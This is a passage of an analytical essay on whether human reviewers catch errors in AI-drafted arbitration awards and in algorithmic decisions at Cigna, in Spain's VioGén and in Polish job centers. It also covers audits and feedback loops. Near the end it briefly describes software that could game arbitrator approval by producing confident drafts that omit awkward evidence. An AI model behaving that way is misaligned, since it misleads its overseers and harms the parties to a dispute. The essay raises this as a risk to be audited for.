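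These are interim results from a simple formula, so we can infer little from them about how a judge would handle a good language-model draft. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older language model, and its decisions were less accurate than the judge's. The study's design may also have affected how much the judge relied on the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models the possibility that judges follow recommendations more readily when they see them in a larger share of cases. An arbitrator on the AAA's platform would see a draft in every case.

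Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They note that judges can consider facts missing from the score, such as remorse, but that irrelevant things like demeanor or fatigue can also sway them. An override could therefore be based on relevant information the score lacks or on something irrelevant.

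The second trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. A district with a median share of judges from the first group resolved an estimated 6.3 percent more cases a year than the average, and appeal rates fell slightly.

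Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the quality of judgments by the same judge from before and after the training. The model rated the later judgment better in 59 percent of pairs. Two experienced lawyers who read 90 of the pairs agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

This is good evidence that judges can work faster without an obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a well-written judgment that overlooks an exhibit might still win such a comparison, and the losing side might not appeal. The judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with writing, so they did not usually start from a complete proposed decision. There appears to be no published trial in which judges or arbitrators reviewed full drafts containing known errors.

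### Why reviewers miss errors

Four explanations appear often in discussions of human review, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Agudo and colleagues' second experiment illustrates it with ratings of the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, while those who saw the wrong rating first gave an average of 28. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because the participants did not know how accurate the system was and a second opinion that might be good deserves some weight. But the witness statements were deliberately clear, so people should have needed little help.

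A second explanation is that people search less once the software has given them an answer. This can't account for much of Agudo and colleagues' result, because the participants received all the witness statements before the rating, but it is more relevant to long files. For each requirement, the Los Angeles tool retrieved 4 or 10 pages from files that averaged 55 pages. If it missed the decisive page, a student who opened only the linked pages would miss it too, though the tool rarely missed that page in the cases used to develop it. The study recorded the students' answers, time and confidence, but not how much of each file they read on their own.

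Reviewers may also agree selectively, accepting advice that fits what they already believe. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people were more likely to accept an algorithm's prediction of high risk for Black defendants and low risk for white ones. The Wisconsin trial provides weaker evidence of a similar pattern. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient toward women at every risk level and stricter toward men with high scores. An arbitrator who believes in enforcing change-order clauses strictly might examine a draft closely only when it awards money for extra work without a signed change order. Her average accuracy could look normal even though one type of claimant kept losing.

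Diffusion of responsibility means that the reviewer takes less care because she feels the software, or the institution behind it, shares the blame. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that decision software can shift responsibility as well as attention and confidence, but does not measure the effect. The experiments described here cannot settle the matter either. The students and online participants had no professional reputation at risk, and nobody would lose money if they were wrong. The judges in Wisconsin and Pakistan decided real cases, but the reported results do not show how responsible they felt. This explanation has the least evidence behind it, though it is plausible for an arbitrator who knows the AAA has tested the software.

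### Comparing the remedies

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has the most direct experimental support. In another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' behavior most accurately when they answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the algorithm's. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first were also less likely to follow wrong advice. But Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice could undo most of the benefit if people saw it before giving their final answer.

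They therefore suggest that the human decide, the AI offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee resolve any disagreement. For the AI Arbitrator, the first step could be the dated note of provisional conclusions that would also help a court. If the final award differed from that note and moved toward the draft, a second arbitrator could review the disputed point. This would preserve her original judgment, but she would have to read the whole file first, so the software would save her much less time.

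Some judges already work in roughly this order. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case in an area he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The AI can still save the judge time on writing, and he can check the draft against the conclusion he has already reached.

People who answer first may also become too attached to their answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a program's prediction. Only a minority changed their answers. The program was wrong about a third of the time, so keeping their answers may have been sensible, but if a program were more accurate than the reviewer, doing so would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

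Citations to the record worked well in Los Angeles, where the students could check a recommendation quickly, but every student with the tool saw citations, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the recommendations. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier research found that free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence that people could verify reduced this effect. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint cut working time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The AAA's platform relies heavily on summaries, so linking each summary sentence to the exhibit that supports it could be worthwhile.

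A reviewer who checks only the draft's citations won't find a document that the software ignored. The Los Angeles tool partly solved this by checking a fixed list of requirements and warning when evidence was missing. The AAA could have its software list every exhibit the draft does not cite. The site manager's email would then appear on the arbitrator's screen even if the software had given it no weight.

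There is much less evidence on making reviewers write their own reasons, which none of these experiments tested. The best support is still the Quebec Court of Appeal's point that writing reasons exposes wrong first impressions. But an arbitrator who already has the software's reasons in front of her could paraphrase them without thinking much. It might be more useful to require her to explain, before she sees the draft, what she makes of the strongest document on each side.

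Withholding the recommendation is the simplest remedy, and the evidence for it depends on whether the reviewer or the machine is more accurate. The Wisconsin researchers calculated that the judge should see the formula's advice only in a small group of cases with several signs of high risk. Showing it in those cases would have reduced errors by only about one case in a hundred, and withholding it in all others would not have increased errors. In Los Angeles, withholding the recommendation would have lowered the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, because the tool was more accurate than they were on all seven requirements.

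An institution could therefore test the software separately on each type of question and show the arbitrator its answer only where that helps. The arbitrator might see the software's arithmetic and timeline from the start, but decide whether the site manager waived the change-order clause before seeing the software's answer on that question. This would require far more detailed testing than measuring a single accuracy figure for the whole award.

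Warnings are easier to provide, but they seem to be only partly effective. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated system that misjudged one type of pattern. In the first phase, they got about a third of those patterns wrong, compared with 4 percent for people without the system. In a later phase, people warned about the risk of error got 15 percent wrong, and those who weren't warned got 24 percent wrong. People who had never used the system got only 6 percent wrong. The kind of warning that might satisfy the EU's AI Act could therefore reduce the problem without solving it.

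Training also changed what Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT for. Those with specific training used it more for summarizing and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to check. That leaves judges fewer errors to catch, which may be easier to achieve than making them better at catching errors.

### Reviewing a full draft award

The Los Angeles task is much like the more factual parts of the invoice dispute. In both, a reviewer works from a file of documents, without live witnesses, and must check whether a document supports a date, a sum or a claim. An arbitrator with a tool like this would probably do better at confirming the invoice total, and might well notice that the inspector's certificate contradicts the deduction for defects.

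The comparison is weaker for the rest of the award. The students answered short questions that lawyers had written in advance, each with a recommendation. The arbitrator reads a continuous argument, in which one early assumption can affect everything that follows. If the draft assumes that the change-order clause applies strictly, the result may be wrong even if every later sentence is accurate. The arbitrator also has to weigh conflicting evidence and settle on a sum, and errors in those tasks are harder to define.

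The people and their incentives differ too. An arbitrator with 30 years in construction law should notice things that a law student would miss, but she may also be more confident and in more of a hurry. She reviews drafts for months or years, earns a share of a fixed fee and may want to be appointed again. None of these experiments included all of those conditions. They also lacked a safeguard that the AAA provides, in which the opposing parties can correct the software's account of the evidence before the reviewer sees it. The real process could therefore perform better or worse than the experiments suggest.

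The Los Angeles researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether regular users become less careful. But court staff will presumably still work from a list of requirements, so the study won't test how often reviewers think of an issue, such as waiver, that is missing from a draft award.

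## Where human review became a formality in practice

Three programs show what can happen when people review software's decisions for years rather than for the few hours of an experiment. An American health insurer used software to refuse claims, the Spanish police use it to score the danger to victims of domestic violence, and Polish job centers used it to sort unemployed people. In all three, staff had a formal role in the decision.

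Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed human review, unlike the programs it often appears alongside, which kept it as a formality. Its software spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and billed them for the difference. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong, until the government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not justify a debt. Restoring the human check would have been an obvious repair for Robodebt, but the other three programs already had one.

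### Cigna's batch denials

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his company's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter signed about 60,000 denials in a single month, according to ProPublica, which investigated the company with The Capitol Forum.

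The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and the software flags claims that do not match. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. Former employees said that the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who refused van Terheyden's claim signed 121,000 of those denials, which at that average would have taken her about 40 hours.

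These doctors had all the formal authority they needed. Cigna argued in court that the process allows them "to review claims and either approve or deny them". The spreadsheet the reporters saw counted only denials, so an override rate can't be calculated from it.

Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Having a doctor read each file would probably have cost more than that.

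Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect payment but not care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

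The reporting led a congressional committee to request Cigna's records, and two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, as ProPublica later reported. Patients sued in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some of the patients pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

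The same ruling shows how hard it is for people to tell what decided their insurance claim. Three of the six patients who sued over PxDx, including the one the case is named after, could not pursue those two legal claims because Cigna's uncontradicted evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their bills. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

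### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, a police officer questions her and enters her answers into a system called VioGén. For years, its first assessment had 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software added up the weighted answers and rated the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with high scores may get patrols near their home or a place in a shelter, while those with low scores mainly get follow-up calls.

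Officers could raise the VioGén score but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms. Eticas took the 95 percent figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have stayed stable, or the officials may have been repeating the old number.

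The 95 percent figure overstates how often officers agreed with the software. Under the one-way rule, an officer who thought a score too high could not lower it, and the records would count that as agreement. But officers could correct a score that was too low, which is the more dangerous error.

Spanish police reviewing scores from VioGén, an algorithm that rates the risk of repeat domestic violence, could spend hours on a case, unlike Cigna's doctors. In 2016 officers near Seville interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order, and the judge refused, citing the score and her husband's clean record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk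 properly and protect her.

The judge was supposed to provide a second human check, but he relied on the score and so repeated the first check. An arbitral institution could make the same mistake by asking a second arbitrator to approve a signed award without giving her the exhibits.

The officer's review is also limited because the officer supplies the answers that the software scores. If the officer asks too few questions, the score and the officer's opinion of it will lack the same information. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low seven weeks before her husband killed her in 2022. She was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and her neighbors said the police never interviewed them. An arbitrator has an advantage because the parties build the file and she can compare it with the draft.

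Outsiders had trouble examining VioGén. Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted, and Eticas worked without access to the system's data. Most existing studies came from people who had helped develop the system or had ties to the ministry or police. The New York Times later drew on reports from a Spanish judicial agency because the ministry would not release VioGén's scores for women who had been killed.

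Spain began using a new version of the software, VioGén 2, in October 2024. It can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials said the update had long been planned. A new police protocol, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). These changes improve the software's inputs more clearly than the officer's review. The Comunidad de Madrid, the region's government, has since asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. Of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners since October 2025, three had a low-risk rating. Four deaths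 are too few to judge the new version by, but they show that killings still follow low ratings.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. Officially, the system advised the caseworker.

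The caseworker could add little during the interview. The software accepted only fixed answers, although the questions sounded open-ended, as HIIG, a Berlin research institute, explains. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. If someone's obstacles were a sick parent and a bus that ran twice a day, the caseworker had to choose the closest option, and the rest did not affect the score. About 33 percent of people were assigned to the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be in this profile.

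Many caseworkers evidently disliked the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centers called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought the system should change. We can't tell from these answers how often staff changed a profile, so the case for calling their review a formality is weaker than in Spain. But the answers show that people can follow software without trusting it, which automation bias alone would not explain.

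The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly arguing that parliament should have specified in the law what data the system could use. The tribunal agreed that the rules were defective, and the government abandoned profiling.

### Why reviewers went along with the software

Workload is the cause with the best evidence. Reviewers may not have enough time for a case even when they know it deserves more. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. In parts of Spain, one officer handles more than 100 victims, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the scores as their work increased during the pandemic.

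All three programs also made agreeing with the software the default. A Cigna doctor could refuse 50 claims with a click, and a Spanish officer who did nothing left the score in place. The AAA's arbitrator likewise receives a complete award and needs only to sign it.

Disagreeing with the software usually meant more work. Under the rules that Eticas describes, Spanish police had to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a medium-risk case every 30 days and a high-risk case within seven days. An officer who raised a score from low to medium therefore doubled the number of routine reassessments, and might also have to find officers for a patrol. Similarly, an arbitrator who restores the $9,000 for the extra wiring has to explain why the change-order clause did not apply, while the software's draft already includes reasons for denying the money.

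Workload and trust in the system seem more likely than fear of blame to explain the 95 percent. Fear of blame could discourage a reviewer from departing from the software, since she alone would answer for a mistaken change. But a Spanish officer risks little by raising a score unnecessarily, and may have to explain a death after leaving it alone. If blame were the main influence, officers should have raised scores often, unless they expected the score to serve as an excuse.

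Reviewers also learned little about their mistakes. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. When van Terheyden appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer then overturned it. The process did not require anyone to tell the doctor who signed the original letter. Spanish police may find out when a woman they rated as low risk is attacked again, but they cannot easily tell when they have rated a woman's risk too high. If they protect her and no attack follows, the protection may have worked or she may never have needed it. Arbitrators hear even less about their mistakes, because parties rarely have grounds to challenge an award over an error of fact or law.

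These causes can build on one another. A reviewer who signs quickly and hears no complaints has some reason to think that quick signing works, and a manager who sees this has some reason to give her more cases.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame and shields the system and the organization behind it. The captain of the USS John McCain is a partial example. The Navy charged him over a collision that a confusing steering display had helped cause.

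The AAA's arbitrator could end up in this position if she had eight drafts due in one week and signed the one that leaves out the site manager's email. Her name would be on the award, but she would not have written the analysis or set her own deadline.

The term would not fit if she had only one draft that week and never opened the exhibits, because she could have found the email and chose not to look. Whether the term fits depends on whether a careful arbitrator with the same queue could reasonably have caught the error, which is hard to judge without the institution's records.

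Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that reviewers often get responsibility without power, and that the executives and engineers who design the review should answer for it. In Cigna's case, the reporters named three of the doctors who signed the denials, but the patients sued the company. In Spain, the court held the state liable for Escarraman's death. Susana Pavlou, co-author of a European Union report on VioGén, sees blame moving away from the human reviewers, because the score "kind of absolves the police" of assessing the case themselves. Ujué Agudo, who led the experiments in which people judged before seeing the software's rating, told the New York Times that the system gets the credit when things go well and the human gets the blame when they don't.

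Blame can therefore fall on the reviewer, the institution or nobody. The AAA's rules protect the arbitrator and the AAA from liability, so the subcontractor could struggle to hold either responsible.

### When the software may have been right

Reviewers may rarely change the software's decisions because those decisions are right. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the design of PxDx, said it was meant to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If it identified them accurately, a doctor who studied each file for 20 minutes might have refused nearly all the same claims. A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers let errors through unless someone shows independently that the software was wrong.

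That evidence is thin for Cigna. The outside doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's records concluded that the test was justified, but this was one claim out of hundreds of thousands. The head of the congressional committee cited an overturn rate of about 80 percent for appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. But those plans cover mostly older Americans, and the denials were of requests for approval before treatment, which did not involve PxDx. Patients also appealed only about one in five of these denials, presumably the ones most likely to be overturned.

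The California law at issue allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. If Cigna's software made the decision, the company could have broken that law even if every refusal was correct. Courts that forbid arbitrators to delegate their decisions take a similar position.

Spain has the strongest evidence of error. Besides the verdict in Escarraman's case, the New York Times found scores for 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ministry replied that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also stressed that such killings are rare, affecting about 0.03 percent of the women who had reported violence.

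The scores appear to have contained useful information, since women rated medium or higher made up about 44 percent of those killed but only 17 percent of active cases in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the killings date from earlier years and police protection may have prevented others. The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent, but that drop is hard to attribute to the software because Spain changed other policies in the same period and could not ethically leave a comparison group unprotected.

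When the designers set the boundaries between risk levels for an earlier version, they also tried to keep the number of women at each level in line with the resources available to protect them. Some women may therefore have received a low rating partly because the police could not protect everyone. An officer who treats such a rating purely as a prediction will be too reassured by it.

Nobody has tested whether officers would have done better by trusting their own judgment more. But in some cases the warning signs were plain. Six weeks before Eva Jaular's former boyfriend killed her in 2021, he stabbed a knife into the couch cushion beside her. VioGén rated her risk as low. A human check should help most in cases like hers, because an officer can see the danger without a statistical model.

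Poland provides the least evidence of error. The job centers' complaints are opinions about the system, and the tribunal objected to the legal basis for the data. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note that outsiders often cannot tell whether the statistical models were applied correctly, because access to such algorithms is restricted. The tribunal's ruling ended the program but did not settle whether the program had put people in the right profiles.

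## Whether auditing outcomes and feeding back corrections can repair the review

Spanish police officers left about 95 percent of VioGén's risk scores unchanged. That figure alone cannot show how many of the unchanged scores were wrong, but an outcome audit can, and a feedback loop can use the audit's findings to improve the software or the procedure. If this works, weak review does less damage because the institution eventually notices the errors its reviewers miss.

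*Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides by Diana Didia, the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, lists an evaluation of the association's AI Arbitrator against completed cases before launch and continuing review through "human edits and oversight" afterwards. The edits are easy to count because the platform holds both the draft and the signed award. But counting them gives an override rate, which cannot show whether the review works.

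### What an override rate hides

Suppose the software gets a share e of its drafts wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those wrong drafts. She also spoils a share f of the correct drafts by changing them to something wrong. The institution sees how often she changes a draft:

overrides = ec + (1 − e)f

The parties care about how many signed awards are wrong:

final errors = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

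Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. The reviewer therefore lowers it only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f, that is, if she corrects more drafts than she spoils.

Two hypothetical reviewers each check 1,000 drafts from software that gets 10 percent of its drafts wrong. Reviewer A corrects 60 percent of the wrong drafts and never spoils a correct one. Reviewer B corrects 15 percent of the wrong drafts and spoils 5 percent of the correct ones.

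| Per 1,000 drafts | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 60 | 15 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 0 | 45 |
| **Overrides** | **60** | **60** |
| Wrong drafts left alone | 40 | 85 |
| **Wrong awards signed** | **40** | **130** |

Reviewers A and B both override 6 percent of the software's decisions. A cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 4, while B raises it to 13, so the parties would be better off if B approved every decision without reading it. With this software, a 6 percent override rate could result in any final error rate from 4 to 16 percent. In practice, the institution knows the override rate but neither the software's error rate nor the final one.

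Better software can also turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. A reviewer who corrects 60 percent of wrong drafts and spoils 5 percent of correct ones lowers a 10 percent error rate to 8.5 percent. If the software improves until only 4 percent of its drafts are wrong, the same reviewer raises the error rate from 4 to 6.4 percent, because she has far fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct drafts to spoil.

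The formulas treat every award as right or wrong, which is too simple for sums of money. If an arbitrator moves the draft's figure halfway to the right one, the arbitrator has overridden the draft, but the award is still wrong. An audit of sums should also record how far the draft and the award each are from the right figure.

### The Los Angeles audit

The best model of a proper audit comes from Worledge and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with law students and default judgments. They checked 188 judgments that a Los Angeles court had already granted to companies that buy unpaid debts.

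The team first decided what counted as an error. Its lawyers worked with the court's judges and attorneys on written guidelines, which went through several revisions. The guidelines split each legal requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the debtor's last payment. A case that failed any of these questions failed the requirement.

Three trained law students then checked each case independently, and the researchers used the majority answer. The students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case. From the number of requests and the staff hours available, the researchers estimated that the court's own attorneys spend about four. At 30,000 requests a year, four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, and 14.1 minutes would take about 7,000. The court would need more than three times the staff for its attorneys to work as carefully as the students.

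The researchers also measured how often the students agreed, because an error rate means little if the people judging errors disagree about what counts as one. Agreement ranged from 88 to 100 percent across the seven requirements. These figures overstate how reliable the students were, because most cases are in order and two people who nearly always answer "satisfied" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this, with 0 meaning that people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 meaning that they always agree. On the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, the students agreed 92 percent of the time, but chance would have produced about 84 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.50. Kappa for the debtor's address was 0.77. Worledge and colleagues thought the scores could be better, so they added a third student and took the majority answer.

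The researchers found that 4 percent of the judgments had major defects and should not have been granted at all. In some of these cases the company had sued too late, and in others it lacked essential evidence. In 10 percent the court had awarded too much, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected before getting a judgment. They estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year.

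The audit measured whether the paperwork met the law's requirements, not whether the defendants owed the money, which many of them probably did. The sample of 188 cases was also fairly small, so a rate of 4 percent has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points by the usual formula.

### Past decisions as an answer key

One part of the Los Angeles sample shows why an audit needs fresh judgments. In 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with major defects, but the court had rejected none. Software that approved every request would have matched the court's record and missed all six. Worledge and colleagues therefore scored their tool against the students' answers rather than the court's decisions.

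The AAA's test before launch may have this weakness. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that the AAA ran more than 1,000 simulated cases based on real disputes it had already closed, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parties and the arbitrators. Testing on this many complete files from real disputes is a good start, but the AAA has not explained how it scored the results. If it counted a draft as correct when it matched the original award, a draft that repeated the first arbitrator's mistake would pass, and one that reached a different result because of an email she had overlooked would fail.

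Didia's slides give "human parity" as the benchmark, rather than perfection. This is reasonable, since the parties' alternative is a human arbitrator. But the AAA cannot know whether its software has reached parity until it knows how often human arbitrators are wrong, and it can learn that only by having several of them decide the same files. Parity can also be a low standard. In the Los Angeles sample, it would have meant granting all six defective requests.

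### Auditing the AI Arbitrator

An audit on the Los Angeles model would start with a random sample of closed cases, including cases where nobody complained. Three arbitrators would decide each case again from the parties' submissions, without seeing the software's analysis, the draft or the signed award. In the invoice dispute, they would first answer factual questions, such as whether the inspector's certificate covers the wiring the contractor calls defective. They would then decide the legal issues and the sum.

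If the three split on whether the site manager had waived the change-order clause, the AAA should not count either answer as an error. If all three relied on his email and the signed award never mentions it, the arbitrator has probably missed something. By comparing their answers with both the draft and the award, the AAA would learn how often the software was wrong, how many of its errors the arbitrator corrected and how many correct drafts she spoiled.

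The sample has to be fairly large. If the true error rate is about 4 percent, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 370 cases. In Los Angeles, three students would need about 260 hours to check that many, which a court could probably find. Arbitrators cost much more. Three of them, each spending six hours per file at $400 an hour, would cost $7,200 a case, nearly three times the AAA's filing fee, or about $2.7 million for 370 cases. Accepting a margin of four points would cut the sample to about 92 cases and the cost to about $660,000. The AAA could save more by having one person check every sampled file for factual mistakes and sending only the doubtful ones to a panel.

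The AAA may not have 92 awards to sample, since the AI Arbitrator had produced none by March 2026. As long as there are few awards, the AAA could have someone decide every case again. Sampling will be easier in the high-volume fields it wants to enter. Didia told LawNext before the launch that disputes between insurers and healthcare providers would come next.

### Testing individual reviewers

A random audit can show whether the whole arrangement works, but it is a slow way to find out which arbitrators read the file. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the AAA would have to audit about 200 of one arbitrator's cases to see how she handled 20 errors.

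Planted errors are quicker. The AAA could take a closed file, remove the inspector's certificate from the draft's reasoning and put the case in the reviewer's queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. With 20 planted errors, reviewer A would catch about 12 and reviewer B about 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Planting an error in a live case to test the arbitrator would be indefensible unless the platform reliably caught it before the award went out, and parties who had paid for a decision might object even then. Using a closed case avoids this, but the AAA would have to pay the arbitrator for work that no party had ordered. The tests must also include correct drafts, because an arbitrator who suspects a test may start changing everything, and the AAA needs to know how often she makes a good draft worse.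 People can also plant only the errors they think of, and putting a wrong sum in a draft takes much less skill than designing one that fails to consider waiver in a file where a good lawyer would raise it.

Comparing arbitrators with one another takes very little work. LawNext reported that the AAA would appoint them in turn, by "round-robin". If it does, each should receive a similar mix of cases over time, and large differences in their decisions would come from the arbitrators themselves. Suppose one restores money for unsigned extras in 30 percent of the cases where a subcontractor claims it, and the others do so in 5 percent. The AAA would have good reason to read her files, but it might find that she differs because only she reads the emails. The parties' objections could also make the mix of cases uneven by moving cases away from certain arbitrators. And if all the arbitrators overlook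 the same thing, comparing them will not reveal it.

The platform lets arbitrators click through from the software's analysis to the source documents, according to LawNext, so the American Arbitration Association (AAA) could also record which exhibits an arbitrator opened and whether she did so before reading the draft. Under the AAA's standards, arbitrators should ensure that automated summaries "never overshadow firsthand examination of evidence". An arbitrator may open an exhibit without reading it, but one who signs an award without ever opening the certificate has almost certainly broken that standard. Arbitrators could feel watched, and they might click through every page just to have it recorded. The record would be more useful for choosing which cases to audit than for judging anyone.

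### When corrections become training data

LawNext reports that arbitrators' changes to the drafts "feed back into the AI system for continuous improvement". Neither LawNext nor the AAA's rules explain how. The AAA might retrain the model on the signed awards, give it past corrections as examples, or have staff read the edits and rewrite its instructions. Such feedback can work very well. If several arbitrators restore money for unsigned extras because a site manager had approved the work, a developer could add waiver to the list of issues the software must consider, which would benefit later subcontractors.

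The software may also learn the reviewers' mistakes. Reviewer A leaves 940 of her 1,000 drafts unchanged, and 40 of those are wrong. Reviewer B also leaves 940 unchanged, and 85 are wrong. If the system treats an unchanged draft as a confirmed answer, it will learn from B's reviews that 85 wrong drafts were correct. Using only the drafts B changed would be worse, because three-quarters of her changes (45 of 60) made a correct draft wrong.

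These effects can build up. Suppose each new version of the software learns to reproduce the signed awards exactly, mistakes included, and the reviewer behaves as before. With reviewer A, the error rate in signed awards falls from 4 percent to 1.6 percent in the next round and keeps falling. With reviewer B, it rises from 13 percent to about 15 percent in the next round and settles at 25 percent. In general, the error rate settles at f/(c + f), where the reviewer corrects as many drafts as she spoils. B's override rate meanwhile rises only from 6 percent to 7.5 percent, so an institution monitoring that rate would see little reason for concern.

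Real software would not copy awards so exactly. Training tends to average out random mistakes, so B's effect would be much smaller than calculated if her mistakes had no pattern. Her effect would be close to the calculated figure if she made the same mistake every time, for example by striking out every claim for unsigned extras.

Anchoring makes the corrections less reliable. If an arbitrator compromises between the software's draft and her own view, the system records the result as the human answer, although the draft influenced it. If she wrote down her provisional conclusions before seeing the draft, the developers could learn from an answer it had not influenced.

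Feedback from the parties is even more selective. They can correct the software's summaries, so it could learn a good deal about misread invoices and misdated emails. But they never see its analysis of the issues, and after the award they can ask only for corrections of minor errors such as miscalculations. A system that learned only from this feedback might improve at arithmetic but still misread the change-order clause.

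Rewarding the software for drafts that arbitrators accept is also risky. Being correct is the most direct way for a draft to be accepted, but a confident draft that leaves out awkward documents may be accepted nearly as often. The override rate would fall in both cases.

The best protection is to keep a set of independently decided cases that the developers never use for training, and to test each new version on them before release. The AAA could then see whether a falling override rate came from better drafts or less careful arbitrators. Its developers could also use only corrections that a second person had checked. Didia's slides mention the ability to "slow, intervene, or pause expansion", and a worse score on the test cases would be a clear reason to do so.

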